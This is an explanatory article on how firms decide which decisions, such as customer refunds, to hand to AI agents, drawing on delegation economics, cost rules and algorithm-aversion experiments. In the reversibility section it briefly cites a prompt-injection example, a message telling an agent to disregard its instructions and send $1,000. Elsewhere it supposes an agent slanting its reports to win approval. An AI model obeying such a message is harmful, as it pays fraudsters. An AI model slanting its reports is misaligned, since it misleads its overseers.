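# How organizations decide which decisions to hand over to AI agents

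## What it means to hand a decision to an AI agent

Organizations have to settle which decisions AI agents may make alone, which need a person's approval and which stay with people. Customer refunds are a common example. In November 2026 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced new features for Amazon Connect Customer, its software for running customer service centers. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, describes how the AI agent handles a complaint from a shopper who received the wrong item. The agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to an employee only if the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case calls for human judgment. Before the update, Amazon's agents could check the status of an order but had to call in a person for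 a return, and the customer often waited on hold.

This is Amazon's own account of a product it sells, so it is little evidence of how well the product works. It does show that someone at the retailer has to set the refund limit. The agent issues refunds below that limit without asking anyone, and an employee reviews those above it. Raising the limit saves staff time on easy cases but exposes more money to the agent's mistakes.

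### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, though there is no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, uses much the same definition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also requires an agent to accomplish tasks independently, with a language model managing the whole workflow. The broader definition works better for studying delegation, because requiring independence tends to exclude the many agents that must keep asking permission. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

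A decision right is the recognized authority within an organization to make a particular decision, such as refunding up to $100 without asking a supervisor. Being able to carry out a decision does not give someone the right to make it. A clerk may know the password to the payment system and still have no right to issue refunds with it, and the same is true of software with access to the system.

Delegation means giving someone or something else the right to make a decision, wholly or within limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero go further in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), where good delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability. That is hard to reconcile with the law on refunds, at least in Britain. Under guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does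 in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A British retailer that delegates refund decisions to software therefore remains liable for them.

Autonomy is how far an agent acts in practice without a person approving or directing each step.

### The stages of a decision

A refund decision has at least five stages: gathering the information (what the customer ordered, what arrived), recommending an answer, approving it, sending the money, and reviewing a batch of past refunds to see whether they were right. A firm can hand each stage to an AI agent separately.

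For one task at L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, an adviser makes the decision and software carries it out. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser issuing a discount code to a customer, which used to take about 15 screens and 10 minutes of clicking. Now the adviser types a prompt. Amazon's product, by contrast, includes a feature for the information-gathering stage alone, which uses past records and current browsing to guess why a customer is getting in touch. Amazon puts its accuracy at more than 90%. A retailer could use that feature and still leave every refund to its staff.

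Software can also do part of the reviewing. Amazon's tools grade agents' performance and let a manager ask in plain language why wrong-item returns rose last week. The Competition and Markets Authority wants people involved in the review. In its worked example of a refund agent, someone with appropriate experience regularly reads the exchanges with customers and checks that the agent applied the correct time limits and amounts.

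Engineers have treated automation as a matter of degree for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) recounts how Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale across four types of function, so that a system can rank high on one and low on another.

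The early stages of a decision have more influence than they appear to. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents in supply chains in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* and found that organizations begin delegating authority when an agent interprets and ranks incoming information, well before it acts on anything. Similarly, an employee who approves a refund after reading an agent's three-line summary relies on the facts the agent included. If the agent left out five earlier claims from the same customer, the employee has approved the refund without really deciding whether the customer should get it.

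### Authority on paper and autonomy in practice

Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). Economists similarly distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

An agent can have more or less authority in practice than it has on paper. Suppose a retailer requires an employee to approve every refund, and the agent sends that employee 400 proposals a day, nearly all of them correct. After a few weeks the employee may well click "approve" without reading, so that the agent is in effect deciding refunds it is only supposed to recommend. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved design problem in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple click to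 produce a risky result is about as risky as one that needs no click.

An agent can also have less autonomy than its formal authority allows. One authorized to refund up to $200 may still send half its cases to staff because its instructions are vague. Firms have reasons to reduce these handoffs. Amazon's new evaluation tools help companies find agents that hand too many cases to people, and classify those agents as underperforming. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, warns that organizations under productivity pressure ratchet up delegation. It proposes a written registry of what the team has delegated, why, and with what results, so that returning a task to people is routine and carries no stigma.

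Usage data show that an agent's autonomy can change while its default rules stay the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that experienced users switch to automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. It interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though the interruption rate doesn't measure how closely users watch between interruptions.

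Autonomy is also distinct from capability. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, by requiring a very capable agent to consult its user before every action or letting a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined work. Developers can also limit what an agent can do by choosing its tools. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot issue a refund, however little supervision it has.

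More autonomy does not reliably bring better results. Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak relationship between an agent's autonomy and its costs in a simulated beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which each link of a supply chain orders stock from the next. Higher autonomy helped links nearer the producer but hurt those nearer the customer. One simulated game is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a single level of autonomy would suit all of a firm's decisions.

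### The usual arrangements

Five arrangements cover most of what firms do. For a refund they look like this:

| Arrangement | Who gathers facts and recommends | Who approves | Who sends the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Agent advises | Agent | Employee | Employee |
| Agent acts after approval | Agent | Employee, every time | Agent |
| Agent acts within limits | Agent | Agent up to the limit, employee above it | Agent |
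| Agent acts alone | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The table has no row for review afterwards because a firm can add it to any of the five rows. Amazon's refund agent belongs in the fourth row. One retailer may use several rows at once, letting an agent act alone on order queries, decide refunds within limits, and only advise on a threatened lawsuit.

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The scheme fits a person working alongside an agent on, say, a research report, but it fits a refund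 desk less well because "approver" covers both an employee who signs off every payment and one who sees only the large ones. Most of the savings come from moving from the first arrangement to the second.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of agents that act alone may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions are cases where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a sealed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

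They also propose a way to measure how much human involvement an agent needs. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds human involvement step by step until the success rate passes a chosen threshold. A firm could adapt this method to decide how much human involvement to require. But a success rate treats all failures equally, so a refund that is $5 too high counts as much as one that empties an account.

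### Features of a decision that recur in the evidence

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it. OpenAI advises developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether the tool can change records or only read them, whether its effects can be reversed and how much money is involved. Five features come up repeatedly in research on delegation.

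The harm from one wrong decision can understate the stakes of handing that kind of decision to an AI agent, because the agent may repeat the error in every similar case until somebody notices. The Competition and Markets Authority gives the example of an agent that does not always take account of a retailer's extended returns policy. Each wrongly refused refund is small, but the regulator urges firms to act especially fast when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

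**Reversibility.** Tomašev and colleagues contrast reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. A retailer can correct a wrongly refused refund when the customer complains, but it may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster. Fraudsters will try to get an agent to pay them. OpenAI's section on safeguards gives the example of a message telling the agent to disregard its instructions and send $1,000.

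Companies differ on whether agents should handle ambiguous decisions. OpenAI recommends agents for work that involves nuanced judgment and exceptions, such as refund approval, reasoning that rule-based software already handles the clear cases. Amazon's agent is supposed to hand a case over to a person when it requires human judgment. Both positions make sense, because ambiguity makes an agent more useful than a fixed rule but also makes its mistakes hard to define and even harder to count. Tomašev and colleagues add that where success is a matter of preference, a person typically has to specify what counts as good.

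**Effort of checking.** Comparing a delivery record with an order takes seconds. Finding out whether a customer really received a broken lamp may take longer than deciding the refund from scratch, and then an approval step either uses up the time the agent saved or becomes a formality. Tomašev and colleagues note that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence work can be expensive enough to make a human the cheaper choice. They also stress the need to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

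Under UK consumer law, a firm is responsible for its AI agent's errors. The Competition and Markets Authority says the firm can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate affected customers. Responsibility within the firm is less clear, since the manager who sets the refund limit, the team that configures the agent and the employee who clicks "approve" may each expect someone else to take the blame. Some of the people harmed also have no practical way to make the firm pay.

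### Two questions

A firm might choose among these arrangements by weighing the five features and picking the cheapest arrangement overall. It might also follow its managers' trust or distrust of algorithms, copy its competitors, or drift toward giving agents more autonomy because nobody has time to check their decisions.

The other question is whether firms correctly price rare severe failures, meaning errors so infrequent that most firms never see one and so costly that they can outweigh the savings. A firm underprices a risk if it counts the risk at less than its expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. The firm may underprice its own losses, or it may price those correctly but ignore the losses that fall on everyone else.

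A run of good results can teach a firm a good deal about how an AI agent handles ordinary cases but almost nothing about its rare, disastrous errors. OpenAI advises human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows," and confidence usually grows from such a run. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous error once in every 10,000 refunds, at random. The chance that its first 1,000 refunds contain no such error is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. About nine in ten firms using such an agent would therefore see a clean record and could reasonably conclude that it was ready for a higher limit.

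Economic theory shows what a firm ought to weigh when it gives up a decision. Laboratory experiments on trust in algorithms can isolate causes, though usually with small stakes, and experiments with managers and founders involve people closer to those who actually decide. Field studies, usage logs and surveys cover real workplaces, but it is harder to tell from them why people chose as they did. The direct record of rare, severe failures by AI agents is short, so older hazards such as pollution, oil drilling and workplace accidents are useful for comparison, as are the prices insurers charge. How fast and how far autonomy would spread without new regulation depends on how organizations choose which decisions to hand over and how they account for such failures.

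## Economic theory of when to give up a decision

Economists developed their theory of delegation for bosses and subordinates, well before AI agents existed. Much of it concerns how people behave when they gain or lose the right to decide, so it is relevant to the staff who work alongside an AI agent as well as to the agent.

### Authority and effort

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a superior and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects that initially look alike. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, but that effort may fail. Their interests only partly overlap, so the subordinate's favorite project gives the superior only part of the profit she would get from her own favorite. At least one project is so bad that neither would choose a project without knowing more about it.

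Suppose the superior keeps formal authority. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks the option she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because his favorite is still better for her than doing nothing. He then has real authority without formal authority. A superior with too many decisions to look into therefore loses control even though no rule has changed, like the employee who approves 400 refund proposals a day.

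He also works harder to learn the payoffs when she can't overrule him. Let *E* be the chance that she learns the payoffs, *b* his benefit from his favorite project, and *β* the fraction of that benefit he gets from her favorite. If she has formal authority, his research matters only when hers fails, so knowing the payoffs is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. If he has formal authority, he gets his favorite when he knows the payoffs and follows her suggestion when he doesn't, so knowing them is worth (1 − *βE*)*b*. With *E* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, knowing the payoffs is worth 0.4*b* to him if she has authority and 0.7*b* if he does. The drawback for her of delegating is that when both of them know the payoffs, he chooses his favorite project instead of hers.

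Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should tend to delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate, and decisions where she can trust his choice. She should keep decisions she already understands well from experience, since his research adds little there. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost, which she does only when the loss from leaving it in place is large. A firm that reviews an AI agent's refunds afterwards has a similar arrangement, as long as it can still get the money back.

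In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and closer checking discourages the subordinate from looking for it. Most models of monitoring imply instead that closer checking improves behavior, because they deal with misconduct that is easy to define beforehand, such as embezzlement. An AI agent presumably isn't discouraged when someone overrules it, so giving up authority to keep a subordinate motivated makes sense mainly when the subordinate is a person.

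### Asking for advice instead

A superior could also ask the better-informed person for advice and decide herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that she does better by delegating, as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, explain why an organization can gain from giving up a decision. A store manager, for example, may favor generous refunds because angry customers make her job harder. If head office decides on refunds, she has a reason to exaggerate how strong each complaint is. Head office expects this and discounts her reports, she anticipates the discount, and the reports end up too vague to be much use. If she decides, she has no reason to distort what she knows and uses all of it, but head office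 has to accept refunds that are somewhat too generous.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the superior worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme, because the prospect of a veto leads the subordinate to distort information again. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, with a model in which delegation does not have that advantage. So theory doesn't settle whether an approval step helps. For an AI agent, much depends on whether it slants its reports, for instance because its developers rewarded it for getting proposals approved. If it reports accurately, Dessein's argument gives a firm no reason to hand over the decision.

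### Dividing authority between a person and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by replacing the superior's own research with an AI. The AI learns the payoffs with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and picks the project that is best for the firm. The firm first gives the final decision to either the AI or an employee. The employee then chooses how much effort to put in. Finally, the one without authority reports what it has learned, and the other decides.

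An employee who knows that the AI will usually decide has less reason to gather information. Athey and colleagues call this "falling asleep at the wheel." An employee who has the authority to decide also makes less effort, because the AI's suggestion is a fallback, but the drop is smaller.

In a hypothetical example, the firm's best choice is worth $100 to the firm, and the employee's favorite is worth $90 to it. The AI finds the best choice half the time. Without an AI, the employee learns what the options are worth 80% of the time. If he benefits half as much from the firm's best choice as from his own favorite, and the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, that rate falls to 60% when he is in charge with the AI as a fallback and to 40% when the AI is in charge.

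| Who decides | Value to the firm if effort stayed at 80% | Value once effort adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, no AI | $72 | $72 |
| Employee, with the AI as fallback | $82 | $74 |
| AI, with the employee as fallback | $86 | $68 |

If the employee's effort never changed, the firm should always put the AI in charge, since the AI would never pick the employee's favorite over the firm's. But once effort adjusts, putting the AI in charge in this example is worse than having no AI at all. The AI should get the final decision here only if it finds the best choice more than 87.5% of the time. Athey and colleagues show that, in general, the AI should always have authority if its chance of finding the best choice is at least as high as the share of the firm's best payoff that the employee's favorite delivers (here 90%). At that point, the employee's interests are too far from the firm's for extra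 effort to make up the difference.

For the same reason, a firm can be better off buying a weaker AI. If the AI in the example is in charge and its success rate rises from 10% to 30%, the value to the firm falls from about $68 to about $65, because the employee's effort drops faster than the AI improves. Athey and colleagues describe a case where the firm may prefer no AI to one with a success rate as high as 89% (again assuming the employee's favorite is worth 90% of the firm's). That case is rather extreme, because it implies that an employee without an AI would always find the answer, so the AI has very little to add.

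Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, depending on who is in charge and whether the firm gains from a better AI:

- **Replacement AI** is in charge, and improving it pays. It is very reliable, and the firm aims eventually to do without the employee.
- **Unreliable AI** is in charge, but the firm deliberately keeps it below what is technically feasible so that the employee stays alert.
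- **Augmentation AI** supports an employee who decides and whose effort barely responds to the AI's quality, so improving it pays.
- **Antagonistic AI** also supports an employee who decides, but the firm biases it toward choices he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them.

Miller (2020) reports Athey's hiring example of the last type. If managers prefer candidates who resemble them, an unbiased AI may spur them to read every application so they can argue for the people they favor. The managers then work harder, but hiring is no less biased. Letting the AI overrule them reduces both bias and effort.

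It is hard to say how often firms face these trade-offs. Espinal Maya's *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centered workplaces and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority. The search probably missed some relevant economics research, but few people seem to have tested the theory.

### A cost rule

Athey and colleagues leave out wages and the cost of running the AI, which are likely to be the first things a firm looks at. A simple rule puts them in. For each arrangement, add the running cost, the review cost and the expected cost of errors (the error rate multiplied by the cost per error), then choose the arrangement with the lowest total. These are invented figures for one refund decision:

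| Arrangement | Running cost | Review cost | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $4.00 | none | 1% × $30 = $0.30 | $4.30 |
| Agent with review | $0.40 | $1.50 | 1% × $30 = $0.30 | $2.20 |
| Agent alone | $0.40 | none | 2% × $30 = $0.60 | $1.00 |

The agent alone makes twice as many errors as the other two but is still by far the cheapest. Review costs $1.50 and prevents only 30 cents' worth of errors. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) similarly conclude in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve the decision.

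Review lowers the error rate by one percentage point, so it saves money when an error costs more than $150. If a mistaken refund costs the retailer the full amount of the refund, the cheapest policy is to let the agent decide refunds of up to $150 alone and have an employee review larger ones. With these figures, having a person decide alone is never the cheapest option, because a reviewed agent is just as accurate and costs less. If a person working alone made errors only 0.5% of the time, that option would be cheapest when an error costs more than $420.

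The limit also depends on how well reviewers catch errors. If they catch a quarter of the agent's errors instead of half, an error has to be more costly before review is worth $1.50, and the limit rises to $300. Careless reviewing is therefore a reason to give the agent more authority, but a firm that assumes its reviewers are diligent will miss this and keep paying for an approval step that does little.

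### Why costly checking favors all or nothing

A firm that gains by dropping review for one refund gains by dropping it for all similar ones. In the example, each refund taken out of review saves the same $1.20. If a cautious retailer reviewed a random half of its refunds, the average cost would be $1.60 per refund, compared with $1.00 if it reviewed none and $2.20 if it reviewed them all.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general version of this result for a worker who chooses how much of a task to delegate and how carefully to check the output. The worker ends up doing everything by hand, delegating everything and checking it, or delegating everything unchecked. Small differences in checking skill can change which of these a worker does, and Huang and colleagues see this as a reason lapses in accountability can appear abruptly.

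In this model, the worker makes the choice but the employer bears much of the consequence. An employee may lose little from a mistaken $500 refund and save several minutes by not checking it, so approving it unread can be rational for her even when it is expensive for the firm. A better AI can make this worse, because people who are poor at checking may stop doing the work themselves while the AI is still less accurate than they are.

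Huang and colleagues use a small sample, one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases, to illustrate the model, not to test it. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. The clinician with the AI matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time than when working alone.

Partial delegation becomes worthwhile again if costs rise faster than the share of work delegated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers the case where unreviewed errors feed into later actions. If *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* the harm from an isolated unreviewed one, and *k* a measure of how strongly errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*kh*), provided that falls between 0 and 1. In the refund example, *c* is $1.50 and *h*, the harm that review would have prevented,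 is $0.30. The share falls below 1 only if *k* exceeds 2, so the retailer should review some refunds only if full autonomy would more than triple the harm from each unreviewed one. That seems unlikely for separate refunds to separate customers. It is more plausible in software development, where one faulty change can break many later ones.

Firms can also sort decisions into groups and delegate all or none of the decisions in each group, as they do when they set a refund limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) generalizes the limit into a "delegation envelope," the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if it is likely enough to meet the firm's requirements, and the required probability rises with the severity of the action. A firm might require a probability of 95% for a $20 refund and 99.9% for closing a customer's account.

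### What the theory leaves out

The models of authority almost entirely leave out severe failures. In Athey and colleagues' basic version, an AI that has not found the best choice makes no recommendation, and the worst outcome is that the firm does nothing. Real AI agents, however, are sometimes confidently wrong. The cost rule does count errors, but a rare error that costs millions can be hard to see in an average cost of $30.

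The cost rule also treats the employee's effort as fixed, but Athey and colleagues show that effort may change. If a retailer measured its reviewers' accuracy before installing an agent, its 1% figure could be out of date within months.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that owners can hand a decision to a machine when the decision's parameters are computable, but that managers' discretion stays valuable because some changes are unforeseeable. For example, an AI agent's error rate on last year's refunds is a poor guide to its error rate in a week when a supplier recalls a product.

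Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how good the AI is. A firm that has just bought an agent has to learn this while using it.

### Widening authority as a record builds up

In Bayesian models of delegation, a firm starts with an estimate of the agent's error rate, revises it as results come in, and changes the agent's authority to match.

In the refund example, suppose review costs $1.50 per refund and catches half of the agent's errors. If an error costs $30, the firm should drop review once it expects an error rate below 10%. If an error costs $300, the threshold is 1%. Suppose the firm starts with a cautious estimate of 20% and is about as confident in it as if it had already seen 2 errors in 10 refunds. It would then need more than 10 error-free refunds to drop review where an error costs $30, and more than 190 where an error costs $300. A single error along the way would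 raise the requirement for the $300 cases to more than 290 refunds in total.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, develops a much more elaborate policy. It gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and assigns the remaining weight to a process the organization has already validated. The AI's weight rises and falls with the evidence, and depends mainly on its validated record, not on the confidence it reports. Dixon ran simulations comparing this policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. Dixon's policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but when the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved directly back toward the validated process did better. These results are only mildly encouraging, because Dixon scored every policy on the objective that the new policy was designed to maximize. Blending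 also suits an investment portfolio better than a decision with no halfway point, such as whether to close an account.

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) argues that an agent's authority should depend on its uncorrected work, because reviewers' corrections hide its errors. In the paper's example, an agent has a measured success rate of 67%, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The finished work is right 90% of the time, which makes the agent look about 35% more accurate than it is. Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulations, but the problem follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an error in the refund example costs $200. Each refund then costs $3.90 with review and $4.40 without it, so review is worth having. A manager who mistakes the 1% error rate of reviewed refunds for the agent's own would expect the agent alone to cost $2.40 per refund and would cancel the review.

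Evidence about an agent also becomes less reliable as products, customers and software change. In Azevedo's model, old results gradually count for less, so if nobody checks an agent, the firm's estimate of it drifts back toward the initial, cautious one, and the agent should lose authority. Firms therefore have a reason to keep reviewing a sample of decisions even where the cost rule wouldn't justify any review, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the error rate they rely on still holds.

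Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested a related approach on financial questions. Their method uses statistical calibration instead of Bayesian updating, but it also gives the AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates. Experts grade a selection of AI answers before deployment, and their grades determine how strictly an automated checker screens answers before releasing them without human review. As the experts graded more answers, the share released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% on average, which still left experts to handle about three quarters of the questions. The error rate among released answers stayed at around 1.20%.

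## Experiments on whether people trust algorithms

A firm that followed the cost rule would hand a decision to an AI agent whenever that was cheapest. The people who choose may not follow the rule, because they distrust software or trust it too much. Psychologists studied both tendencies long before today's AI agents existed, mostly using simple statistical models. These models usually forecast better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a review of 136 studies on health and behavior in which algorithms did about 10% better than human forecasters on average.

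### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to know why people turn down the better forecaster. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted how well the applicant later did compared with classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same facts.

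Three groups began with 15 practice applicants. One saw how well the model did, another saw how well its own members did, and the third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. People who saw both the model's results and the human's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of these 741 people, across five experiments, had seen it do better. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participant's own.

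The effect isn't always large. In the biggest experiment, 1,036 online workers ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, and the model's rankings had about half as much error as theirs. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people started out expecting far too much of it. Online workers who had seen no results thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. But they also expected to get about 17 right themselves, and they got 2. Many people who saw both sets of results still chose the worse forecaster. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but their confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed after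 they saw that they had made larger mistakes.

Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors are hidden or very rare. If so, people's aversion to algorithms they have seen make mistakes offers little protection against rare, severe failures. For example, employees would regularly see reasons to distrust an agent that gets one refund in 20 slightly wrong, but most firms would see no reason to distrust one that makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 refunds, even if its expected loss is higher.

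### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a math test and told them that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying on their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

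The size of the allowed adjustment barely affected how many people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could, 71% chose it with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Participants didn't use the full adjustment allowed, and those with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

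Giving people more freedom to change a model's forecasts could make the results worse. In the airline task, some participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. They chose the model as often as people who could make only small adjustments, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't change any, partly because some participants made large changes.

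A firm could use this finding to get employees to accept a good agent. The finding is also a little worrying, because a 2-percentile adjustment gives people hardly any control. Employees may similarly feel comfortable with an agent because they have an "approve" button, whether or not they could catch a serious error.

### More weight for the same advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They changed only the stated source of the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. The researchers truthfully told some participants that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses.

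Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and then says 152 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 for advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for advice labeled as coming from people.

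The same gap appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm, 0.21 for people) and when they guessed how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

Some apparent distrust of algorithms may be confidence in oneself. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task from the 2015 experiments without showing anyone's results, and found that 88% of people chose the model over another participant but only 66% chose it over themselves. Expertise seems to matter too. When 70 US national security professionals made forecasts, they largely ignored advice from both algorithms and people. With algorithmic advice available, they forecast less accurately than online participants,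 who made more use of it.

Even people who favor algorithms may use them too little. In a further experiment, participants could take advice from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. They would have done best to adopt its answer outright, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

The two teams' findings are compatible, since people seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. Logg's participants never saw how accurate the algorithm was. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who saw no results also favored the model or were about evenly split.

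The two teams also studied different decisions. The other team's participants weighed advice and made the final decision themselves, like an employee who decides on a refund after hearing an agent's recommendation. Dietvorst's participants had to commit to all of the model's forecasts before seeing them, which is closer to letting an agent act alone. So an employee's willingness to listen to an agent is weak evidence that she would let it decide.

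Information about performance can also raise trust. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed experiments on medical care that others had read as showing a general preference for human providers. People preferred the human when the two had equal records, but preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. *In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings were about equally divided. Learning more about the algorithm changed many people's minds, but many others did not change theirs.

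### Hundreds of experiments combined

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different scales, researchers convert each result to a common unit, often Cohen's *d*. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual responses vary. In the studies below, a negative *d* means people responded less favorably to AI than to a human.

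If comfort ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a *d* of −0.21 is a difference of about 0.3 points. Assuming bell-shaped responses, a randomly chosen person who rated the human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At a *d* of −0.50, the figure is about 64%. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

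Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found aversion to AI on average (*d* = −0.21). The effects varied so widely that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to strong appreciation (0.78).

Several of their breakdowns bear on delegation:

| Comparison | Average *d* |
|---|---|
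| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
| AI compared with a non-expert | 0.01 |
| Legal matters and public safety | −0.45 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |
| Studies from 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Studies from 2020 onward | −0.12 |

The difference between extensive and limited autonomy suggests that people object more to an AI that decides than to one that helps. The figures for experts and non-experts suggest that people would resist an agent less if it replaced a refund clerk than if it replaced a doctor.

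Aversion has also faded, though unevenly. In the most recent studies, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behavior (−0.19) still favored humans. The latest of these studies came out in 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who have spent years using capable AI systems. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

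Strictly defined, algorithm aversion requires the algorithm to do at least as well as the human, so these averages partly reflect something else. Only 137 of Zehnle's 440 effects clearly meet that condition. The average effect was −0.23 where the AI and the human performed equally well, and −0.11 where the AI was better, which is too close to zero to count as aversion. People were most negative (−0.53) where the AI was worse and it was reasonable to prefer the human.

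Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but their separate comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.16 in studies with real incentives and −0.22 in those without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The few results from field settings were slightly more negative than the rest (−0.25 compared with −0.21).

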